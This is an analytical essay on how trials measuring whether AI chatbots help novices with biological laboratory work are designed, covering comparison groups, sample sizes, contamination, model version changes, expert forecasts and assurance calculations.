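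Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. Developers need an estimate of uplift for decisions like this, which are close to yes or no. To choose which protections to add, they need to know where the help comes from, and detailed observation is more useful for that.

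Trials with too few people give imprecise estimates. The first-attempt results at Los Alamos imply a difference of 40 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −16 to 73. The difference is not statistically significant, but taking this as evidence that AI was harmless would be a serious mistake. Romero-Severson and colleagues were right to emphasise what they observed in such a small study.

They also propose that the size of the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people. They reason that a group of 100 could reveal uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence doesn't determine how often AI helps. Even if AI did help 1% of the time, testing 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such case, and a 95% chance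 would require about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show that the AI had caused it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and these counts can be tested statistically. If people without AI made six serious mistakes on average and people with AI made three, with a standard deviation of three in both arms, about 16 people per arm would give 80% power. The researchers would have to define a serious mistake in advance and have someone count mistakes without knowing who had AI. They would also need evidence that people who make fewer mistakes are more likely to finish the task.

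Romero-Severson and colleagues want a few large studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out where uplift occurs. Developers could then turn the findings into automated tests for each new model. Such studies would need a comparison group and enough people to tell a pattern from chance, so the proposal depends on much of what the researchers reject when they argue against hypothesis testing. Health researchers routinely combine the two approaches by running a trial alongside a process evaluation, which studies how people use an intervention.

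### Laboratory work at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made stronger claims than the American pilots. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of testing. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they would have been with only the internet. It also reports that AISI tested this capability in a real laboratory.

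Without a baseline, a ratio of five could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%. The figure also concerns written plans, not the ability to carry them out.

According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. This is important if true, but it doesn't show how much the model helped, since novices at Los Alamos also succeeded without AI. AISI could make the finding far more useful by publishing the number of participants and the success rate in each arm, which shouldn't require revealing how anyone did the task.

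AISI also found, according to Transformer, that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. That would bear directly on hands-on work, where much of the difficulty is finding out what went wrong. It also makes the expert help at Los Alamos seem a less neutral way to keep volunteers moving, since a specialist's advice may be a close substitute for the AI's. Hong and colleagues cite what appears to be this AISI report among the laboratory studies that were very small, short, or both, so a larger trial would probably need to confirm its findings before they could outweigh the result of the eight-week trial.

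The UK has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab could afford much larger trials than these pilots, though the developers' money would raise the same concern about conflicts of interest as their role in the eight-week trial.

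### What notebooks and transcripts add to the eight-week trial

In the eight-week trial, many participants in the AI arm started their laboratory work on the cloning task with a wrong plan, according to an analysis of the arm's records by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that these plans caused many of the failures. The trial's lack of significant uplift is often attributed instead to novices' lack of manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply.

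The analysts reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's records and read their conversations with the models. Their most detailed results concern a step that needs no manual skill: choosing pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a method for joining them. This step has a known correct answer, so the analysts could check participants' notebooks against it. Their count covers the whole AI arm, so it doesn't depend on which conversations they chose to read.

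In Hong and colleagues' data, 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues discovered that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. They reclassified each participant by the materials used in their last attempt.

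| Outcome in the AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

In their last attempt, 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% the original coding implied. Nearly twice as many people failed after a wrong choice (31) as after a workable one (17).

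The 41% probably overestimates how well the other participants could have done. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. Classifying people by their last attempt adds a further bias. Someone might have used the right pieces, failed through clumsy technique, blamed the pieces and switched to the wrong ones. That person would count as having chosen wrongly, whereas successful participants had no reason to switch. If ten of the 27 did this, the hands-on success rate would be 12 out of 39, or 31%.

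Notebooks also don't show whether the participant or the model was responsible for a wrong choice. A participant might have ignored good advice, or asked a question too vague for the model to answer reliably. Transcripts help establish the cause. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and responded badly to poor prompts. Hong and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their transcripts, where participants readily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers for cloning. Some of the shortfall therefore came from the models and some from how people used them, and neither part reflects a lack of manual skill.

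The models failed at a computer-based step despite their excellent benchmark scores. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the main models in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But those questions included the relevant details, whereas the novices in the trial had to work out what to tell the model.

Better advice could have noticeably raised the AI arm's success rate in cloning. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with 18% for the comparator arm. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had succeeded at only half the 41% rate, the AI arm's figure would have been about 24%. Both figures are higher than the 16% that the AI arm achieved, but even at 32%, two thirds of the arm would not have succeeded.

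This analysis also explains the failures within one arm better than it explains the difference between the arms. Researchers would have to classify the comparator arm's notebooks in the same way to learn whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference at the planning step. If people without AI made just as many wrong choices as people with it, the models failed to help with a problem that should have suited them, but if people without AI made fewer, bad advice may have cancelled out a benefit elsewhere.

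Hands-on difficulty still matters. In the virus production task, the researchers supplied the necessary DNA, but about three quarters of the participants who qualified failed, with or without AI. Participants also had other decisions to make, so the failures weren't necessarily due to poor technique, but the results suggest that correct DNA would not have been enough.

The disagreement arises partly because people use "tacit knowledge" for very different abilities. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak arrange these abilities by how long they take to learn. They estimate that learning manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only basic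 skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

Jia and colleagues offer mixed evidence that manual laboratory techniques are easy to learn. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students compete each year to engineer organisms. Most of those people had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, so their success doesn't show how quickly someone could learn alone. The eight-week trial is better evidence. Without AI or a teacher, most novices passed the pipetting test and just over half succeeded at cell culture, but few produced enough virus. These results fit the claim that manual techniques can be learned fairly quickly, but they also suggest that eight weeks is too short for most people to learn harder procedures.

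Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Greater uplift seems likely for cloning, where many people failed because of a wrong choice. The effect on the whole sequence is harder to predict, because novices who get past one obstacle may fail at the next unless the newer models' advice helps there too.

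## What people who run these trials report about comparison groups and changing models

Published papers seldom explain the compromises behind an uplift trial, and the safety documents that accompany new models explain even fewer. One practitioner complained that these documents often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners in July and August 2025 to collect some of this unpublished experience. The interviewees' accounts are especially useful on the choice of comparator, because that choice alone can determine whether the same performance with AI looks like a large uplift or none.

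### Who the interviewees were

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for interviews. They started with authors from ten studies found in a literature search, staff at AI developers that had reported uplift studies, and researchers suggested by two of the paper's senior authors, who run such trials themselves. They then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Sixteen people (30%) agreed to take part, though the paper gives 32%, which would be 17 people. RAND released an earlier version of the paper in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and says that papers in this series may not have been formally peer reviewed.

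Six of the 16 studies that interviewees discussed were about biology, and others covered cybersecurity and medicine. Seven looked at worst-case misuse. Two researchers independently labelled each transcript using a list of 30 topics, and nobody labelled an interview they had conducted. The team did not calculate how often the two agreed, because they wanted to interpret the interviewees' accounts rather than measure anything. They also write "several experts" instead of giving a number. The interviews are therefore good evidence that certain problems occur, but they can't show how common those problems are or how much they distort results.

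Fourteen of the interviewees worked for American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others. This is a serious gap, because developers run many of the trials that inform decisions about model releases, and they know most about unannounced changes to those models. Later interviews raised few new themes, which Paskov and colleagues take as a sign that they covered the main problems. It could also mean that people who recommend one another tend to notice the same problems.

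### One success rate and four ratios

The studies used comparators ranging from basic internet search to other software and human experts. Measured uplift depends on what the comparison group may use. The invented figures below illustrate this for a task at which 40% of people succeed with a new model.

| Comparator | Success rate | Ratio for the new model | Policy question the ratio answers |
|---|---|---|---|
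| Internet with all AI blocked | 20% | 2.00 | How much has AI, up to and including this model, raised what people can do? |
| Internet search with AI summaries | 30% | 1.33 | What does the model add for someone who would otherwise just search the web as it is now? |
| Last year's model | 36% | 1.11 | What would releasing this model add if last year's stays available? |
| Human tutor | 45% | 0.89 | Can the model replace personal help from an expert? |

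A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what the release would change, so last year's model is often the right comparator, provided people would otherwise have it. A company can withdraw its older model unless the public has already downloaded it. Choosing a comparator therefore depends partly on forecasting which models will remain available.

By contrast, a government deciding how strong its defences against biological attack should be has to plan for everything people can do, whichever model made it possible. The comparison with an AI-free internet is more useful for this purpose, and the 40% success rate may be even more useful.

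The ratio of 0.89 is less reassuring than it looks because few people planning an attack could find a willing tutor. Suppose that ten people in a thousand could, and the other 990 had only the AI-free internet. About 203 of the thousand would succeed, compared with 400 if all of them used the new model. The model helps each person less than a tutor would, but it nearly doubles the number who succeed because everyone can use it.

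If the comparison group can use whatever they normally would, the result depends on the habits of the people recruited. Even a group without AI has some earlier technology. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Interviewees suggested that researchers choose the comparator by scientific consensus or by consulting the people who will use the result. The second is more likely to help, because the right comparator depends on what those people have to decide.

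### How updating the comparator can hide growth

If researchers replace the comparator each year with the latest technology in ordinary use, every trial may find a small effect while people's abilities grow a great deal. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the success rate with an AI-free internet and p<sub>t</sub> the rate with the model of year *t*. The total growth after *n* years is the product of the yearly ratios:

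p<sub>n</sub> / p<sub>0</sub> = (p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>0</sub>) × (p<sub>2</sub> / p<sub>1</sub>) × … × (p<sub>n</sub> / p<sub>n−1</sub>)

If the baseline success rate (p<sub>0</sub>) is 20% and each year's model multiplies the success rate by 1.2, it reaches about 50% after five years, or 2.5 times the baseline. But if each trial compared the new model only with the previous one, a developer that acted only on a ratio above 2 would never act. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

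Low statistical power makes the problem worse. A trial comparing 40% with 20% needs about 80 people per arm for 80% power at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, but one comparing 40% with 36% needs about 2,300. With only 80 per arm, the second trial would detect the difference about 8% of the time. A developer could therefore accurately report "no significant uplift over our previous model" year after year.

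Keeping the comparator fixed credits the new model with help that people could already get elsewhere, so a company might hold back a model that adds almost nothing to existing risk. A fixed comparator also becomes harder to reproduce over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions comparison groups restricted to "2023 level online resources", which is a way to exclude AI's influence, but search engines now include AI, and many newer web pages contain AI-written text that stays accessible even when chatbots are blocked.

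The best trial has three arms: the new model, the technology people use today, and an internet as free of AI as the researchers can manage. Comparing the first arm with the second shows what the release adds, and comparing it with the third shows how far abilities have grown. If three arms are too expensive, researchers should at least publish the success rate in every arm they run. Reusing an old comparison group's results would be cheaper, but people and tasks change between studies, and the comparison would not be randomised.

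### When people refuse to work without AI

An AI-free comparison group can also fail because people won't join it. METR (2026) had this problem in a trial of software developers, who are much easier to recruit than people for a biology laboratory. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted over 800 tasks from their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

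By then many developers disliked working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Holding back tasks changes what the trial measures, even if the random assignment works. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will find a saving of only about 17%. Failing to finish assigned tasks is a different problem, because it happens after assignment and can leave the two conditions with different kinds of finished work.

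The second trial's raw results suggested that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial (95% interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. They do seem too low, since people who expect the most from AI have the strongest reason to avoid working without it. But their expectations are weak evidence of how much the figures understate the benefit.

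METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and having researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each person to a single condition, which would stop people from choosing tasks with both conditions in mind. But some might then refuse to join because they could spend the whole study without AI. In biology trials, researchers usually set the tasks and assign each person to one arm, so participants can't hold back tasks, but they can decline to enrol. As AI use spreads, people willing to spend weeks without it may become less typical, and it will be harder to fill an AI-free comparison group with ordinary novices.

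### Problems that researchers can reduce

When a model changes during a study or participants in the comparison group secretly use AI, researchers can take practical measures to bring the treatment or the comparison closer to what the protocol describes.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model start refusing more requests after the provider withdrew access to the earlier version but kept the same name. Changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or attached tools can have similar effects. If half of each arm takes part before such a change and half after it, and the uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 5, the trial's overall estimate would be 12.5 points, which is wrong for both versions.

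Access to a frozen version removes this problem, but the provider has to agree to keep that version running, and outsiders need some way to check that it has. Recording dates and version numbers is weaker, because researchers can compare results before and after a model change but have fewer participants in each period. A frozen model may also be out of date by the end of a long trial. Allowing newer models, as the eight-week laboratory trial did, is reasonable if the question is what people could do with the best models on sale, but it makes the result harder to attribute to any one model.

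Interviewees suggested separate rooms or schedules, restricted laptops and blocked websites to stop the comparison group from secretly using AI. The eight-week trial used similar measures. Some interviewees also proposed an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty, though this would reveal only some of the contamination and would not undo it.

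Another suggestion, removing rule-breakers from the data, can create a new bias. If the people who cheat are the most determined members of the comparison group, removing them leaves a weaker group and makes AI look more helpful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis and then estimating the effect among people who follow their assignment:

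effect among compliers = difference between arms / (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the comparison arm)

Suppose the difference between the arms is 15 points, everyone in the AI arm used AI, and a quarter of the comparison arm secretly did too. The corrected effect is 15 / 0.75, or 20 points. If only 10% of the comparison arm admits to using AI, the formula gives 16.7 points. The correction also assumes that being assigned to an arm affects results only through AI use, which is doubtful if people without AI get discouraged.

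*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends bonuses for reaching milestones, to reflect that real attackers may be highly motivated, but bonuses also give the comparison group a reason to cheat. Supervision is therefore more important in trials that pay well.

Participants can also affect one another without using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of someone contaminating a shared laboratory hood and spoiling the next person's samples. If separate equipment is impossible, researchers can randomly assign whole groups that share equipment. The trial then needs more people, by a factor of

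1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. With groups of eight and a ρ of 0.1, the trial needs 1.7 times as many participants.

### Problems that require a judgment

Participants who expect a chatbot to help may persist longer, and blinding the graders doesn't prevent this. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the comparison group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for an effect of AI, but participants will still notice that they have no AI. If the comparison group gets an older model instead, both groups can use the same interface without being told which model they have. However, this design doesn't work for a trial that has to measure the effect of having any AI at all.

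Experts also have to decide whether uplift should include the extra effort people make because they expect a chatbot to help. That effort is part of the effect of giving people access to the model, but it distorts estimates of how good the model's advice is. Even in a trial that measures the effect of access, a volunteer's confidence about a harmless exercise may differ from an attacker's confidence about an attack.

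Skill with AI affects results in a similar way. Suppose a model adds 5 percentage points to the success rate of people who use AI badly and 25 points for people who use it well. If 80% of participants use it badly, the average uplift is 9 points. If 80% use it well, the average uplift from the same model is 21 points. One interviewee thought someone who had never used such a system would show little uplift but might do much better after six months of practice.

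Randomising people separately within skill levels (stratification) makes a chance imbalance between the arms less likely, but it doesn't determine how skilled the participants should be. Another interviewee distinguished between how well people use AI now and how well they would use the same model a few years after its release. Training participants better reflects later use, so it suits a decision about a model that will be available for years. Most practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* also favoured trained or experienced users when a study aims to find the most a model could contribute. Both arms should get the training, in case it teaches biology as well as AI use.

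Researchers could randomly assign both AI access and training, then compare the uplift with and without training. This would show how much risk might grow as users improve, but detecting a difference between two uplifts takes about four times as many people as detecting a single uplift of the same size.

Training and stratification do not address the largest difference between participants and attackers, which is intent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know much more about the subject. Students are easier to recruit, but they may give up sooner than someone committed to an attack. Researchers can measure education and laboratory experience and adjust the results for them, but they have no sample of real attackers from which to learn how intent changes the effect of AI.

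Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion to study staged product releases by comparing people who get access early with those who get it later. If location or server capacity determines who gets early access, the comparison can be nearly as good as a randomised one, and it includes real users. This would work for office productivity, where companies can observe the outcome. It is much less promising for biological misuse, because attacks are rare and researchers can't observe most preparations for them.

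### What the proposed standards make authors disclose

Two proposed standards would make more of these judgments visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts, has 28 reporting criteria for benchmarks and an appendix with provisional guidance for uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines on the design and reporting of randomised trials.

| Expert choice | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, provisional guidance | *Principles and Guidelines* |
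|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Report rule-breaking and the steps taken against it | Specify the comparator and justify it |
| Participants | Say how "novice" was defined and how people were recruited | Justify the target population and report how closely the sample matches it |
| Task and outcome | Explain how the task was chosen and whether experts advised on it | Name one primary outcome in advance and explain how AI is expected to affect it |
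| AI system | State the models, safeguards and extra tools | Fix the version and report any changes |
| Skill with AI | Report earlier experience and any training | Measure skill before assigning people to arms |
| Size of effect that matters | Say what the sample was large enough to show | Set a threshold for practical importance in advance |

The guidance in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is weakest on comparison groups. The paper acknowledges in its discussion that researchers have a lot of freedom in designing a comparison group, but it doesn't recommend that they justify their choice. Its guidance on tasks is stronger because it recommends explaining why a task was chosen and how success was measured. This matters because many of the practitioners interviewed for the paper doubted that written plans were a realistic proxy.

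Some of the benchmark criteria would also be useful for trials. Under these criteria, developers should state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, when they set that threshold, and whether there were notable disagreements about the result. If a company reported the same information for an uplift trial, readers could tell whether it had defined "acceptable" before or after seeing the data.

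*Principles and Guidelines* also has a template for stating results that includes the population, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparator and the period. For the eight-week laboratory trial, the claim would be that giving mostly undergraduate novices in Boston access to mid-2025 models changed the share who completed all three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with internet access without AI, over eight weeks. This is clumsier than "AI did not help novices", but much harder to misuse in an argument about newer models or different people.

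The statistical requirements would be difficult to meet. *Principles and Guidelines* advises planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies offer no guide. To detect an effect of that size with 80% power at the paper's strict false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a two-arm trial would need about 330 to 590 people in total, three to five times as many as the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews. For a costly laboratory trial, it would be better to accept a smaller sample and report the uncertainty than to make this target a condition for running the study.

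*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves trials. It also recommends that researchers share their data and materials and have someone independent verify them, but sharing everything from a biological trial could be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a practical compromise in which developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a national AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The public would still have to trust that body's judgment, but someone other than the developer would have seen the evidence.

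Disclosure also leaves researchers free to choose a convenient comparator. Two teams could follow *Principles and Guidelines* in full, justify their comparators, and report ratios of 2.00 and 1.11 for the same model. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees therefore want standard comparators for common settings. Experts would still have to choose the standard, but they could do so before anyone knew which comparator made a particular model look safe.

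## How well experts predict the results, and how their judgment can be elicited

The designers of a trial have to guess in advance how often people in each arm will succeed, because the number of participants they need depends on those two rates. For the eight-week laboratory trial, both the designers' planning figures and the forecasts of 77 outsiders were far too high for the AI arm.

### Forecasts of the eight-week trial

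Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, near the end of the trial, and Parry and colleagues ran the forecasting study for the institute. Before the results were in, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices without AI and 27% of novices with it to complete the three core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of novices without AI and 5.2% of those with it completed them.

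The trial gives only weak evidence that the median forecaster overrated novices without AI, but very strong evidence that this forecaster overrated novices with AI. If the true success rate without AI had been the forecast 12%, a group of 76 would still have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. If the true rate with AI had been the forecast 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million.

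The superforecasters came closest to the results, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. This ranking is uncertain because each group was so small. Comparing the virologists' forecasts for the AI arm with everyone else's gave p = 0.065, and comparing the superforecasters' with those of the two specialist groups gave p = 0.24. Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare averages, so a few extreme forecasts could have hidden a real difference between typical members of the groups. When they resampled the forecasters at random, the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of the samples.

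Another of their results suggests that the virologists really did do worse. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions, and the top 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, virologists would be missing from the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. However, the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary. The questions also all concerned one trial in which novices did badly, so anyone who was generally pessimistic about novices would have scored well on most of them without necessarily understanding the trial better.

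The superforecasters' advantage also depends on what they were predicting. They were much better at judging how hard the tasks were, but not clearly better at judging what AI would add. Their medians imply a gain of 8 percentage points and a doubling of the success rate. The virologists' medians imply a gain of 10 points but a ratio of only 1.33, which is closer to the observed ratio of 0.79. (Subtracting or dividing medians is only a rough guide to the effect that a typical forecaster expected.)

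Three months later, after learning the result and seeing one another's predictions, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. Such close agreement is surprising, because four successes among the 77 novices with AI are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, and the forecasters also had to allow for better models. Many of them may have moved their forecasts close to the result they had just seen.

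METR rightly argues that predictions registered in advance are a useful reference point for a trial's result. Without them, almost any result can look obvious afterwards. But Active Site asked for these forecasts too late for them to affect the size of the trial, where they could have been most useful.

### Forecasts in other fields

Social scientists have much more experience of forecasting the results of trials. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where researchers invite predictions of their results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the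 field of the study did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

An earlier analysis, *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022), covered five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted experimental results. They did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. This is compatible with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that forecasts are informative. If three treatments have true effects of 0, 2 and 4, a forecaster who predicts 6, 8 and 10 ranks them perfectly, but predicting zero every time would be closer on all three. Subtracting the forecaster's usual overestimate would make the predictions very useful.

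Showing a panel of experts disappointing pilot data may not correct their forecasts. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were too optimistic and barely responded to information about a pilot that had found no effect. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to it.

Expertise can help forecasters. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted social trends month by month. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of a public sample, but scientists with expertise in the subject did better than those without. The teams had past data on the trend they were predicting and could revise their forecasts after six months. Virologists have no comparable data on novices working alone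 with a chatbot, which may be why their laboratory knowledge helped their predictions so little.

AI systems can also forecast trials. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 questions from 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. For five of the six models tested, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the range meant to contain 80% of them.

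Converted to the same units, the median forecasters' error about AI's effect in the laboratory trial was roughly 0.66 standard deviations. The comparison favours the models, because economics experiments usually have small effects and the models could draw on a large literature about similar experiments. Vivalt also had no human forecasts for the same questions, and could use only about a tenth of the questions drawn from the plans, mostly because the rest had no matching result. An AI forecast is cheap enough to be worth adding to a panel's, but there are too few uplift trials to show whether it should be given much weight.

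### The guesses behind the sample size

Hong and colleagues planned the laboratory trial around success rates for each core task, which they estimated from pilot simulations. Comparing these estimates with the actual results shows where the planning went wrong.

| Task | Internet only: planned | Internet only: observed | With AI: planned | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
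| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The designers expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture. They planned for a gain of 27 points in cloning, but participants with AI did slightly worse than those without it. AI apparently helped most with cell culture. Hong and colleagues write that unaided novices did much better at cell culture than anticipated, but their planning figure for this group was almost exactly right, so they must have meant some other expectation.

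If success at one task had nothing to do with success at another, the planned rates for the three tasks would multiply to 13.0% without AI and 31.2% with it. Hong and colleagues assumed that people who succeed at cell culture are also more likely to succeed at virus production, with a correlation ρ of 0.40. For two yes-or-no outcomes with success rates p and q, the probability of succeeding at both is

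pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

Without AI, this gives 32.1% for the two tasks together. Multiplying by the 58.5% for cloning gives the planned 18.8%. The same steps give 39.4% for the AI arm, one point below the published 40.4%, but the difference is too small to matter much.

The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

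where p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are the success rates without and with AI. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, and for 90% power, z<sub>β</sub> is 1.282. The last two columns below apply this approximation to several pairs of rates. They are new calculations, not figures from Hong or Parry and their colleagues.

| Source of the assumed rates | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm | Power with 75 per arm |
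|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 72 | 91% |
| All forecasters (medians) | 12% | 27% | 115 | 76% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 8.2% | 16.2% | 282 | 45% |
| Virologists (medians) | 30% | 40% | 385 | 36% |
| Doubling of the observed comparator rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 347 | 39% |

Instead of 72 people per arm, Hong and colleagues give 75, which matches a slightly different version of the formula. The assumed correlation had little influence, since the rates under independence, 13.0% and 31.2%, would have required about 85 people per arm. The expected gain mattered far more. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but they would have led to the largest trial because they implied a modest gain over an already high success rate.

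After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the comparator arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. They found that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%. The trial was therefore more likely than not to miss a near-doubling of the share of novices who could complete the core tasks.

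The designers made two planning errors that partly cancelled out. They overestimated success at cloning and virus production, but they also underestimated how often the same few people would succeed at every task, because they assumed that success at cloning was unrelated to success at the other two tasks. Designers who ask a panel to estimate the difficulty of a long task should therefore ask about each stage and about how success at one stage relates to success at others. For example, they could ask, "Of the people who succeed at cloning, how many will also succeed at virus production?" Specialists can discuss this question, and a pilot can partly check their answers.

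### Averaging power over several possible effects

Each of these power figures assumes one particular effect. O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, point out that researchers are usually quite unsure how large the true effect is, so power at a single assumed value is a poor guide to a trial's chance of success. Their alternative, *assurance*, is the average of the power over a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses what people believe about the effect before the trial:

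assurance = ∫ power(θ) × π(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the unknown success rates (or the effect they imply) and π(θ) is the prior. In UKRI's *Assurance methods for adaptive clinical trial designs*, a description of a publicly funded British research project, researchers first fix the trial's format and analysis, then obtain the prior from experts, and then calculate the probability that the trial will succeed.

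With only a few scenarios, the integral becomes a weighted average. Suppose the designers of the laboratory trial had given equal weight to their own rates, the forecasters' medians, and a doubling from 6.6%. With 75 people per arm, the assurance would have been (91% + 76% + 39%) / 3, or about 69%, compared with 91% power under their own rates alone. The third scenario uses the trial's result, which nobody knew at the planning stage, but replacing it with the superforecasters' medians gives a similar assurance, 71%. Reaching 90% assurance over the original three scenarios would have taken about 200 people per arm.

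All of those scenarios assume that AI makes some difference. If the designers had given a 25% chance to its making none and divided the rest equally among the other three, the assurance would have fallen to 53%. The drop would not have been a fault in the design, because a trial of an unhelpful model should find no effect, and its false-alarm rate limits how often it will find one anyway.

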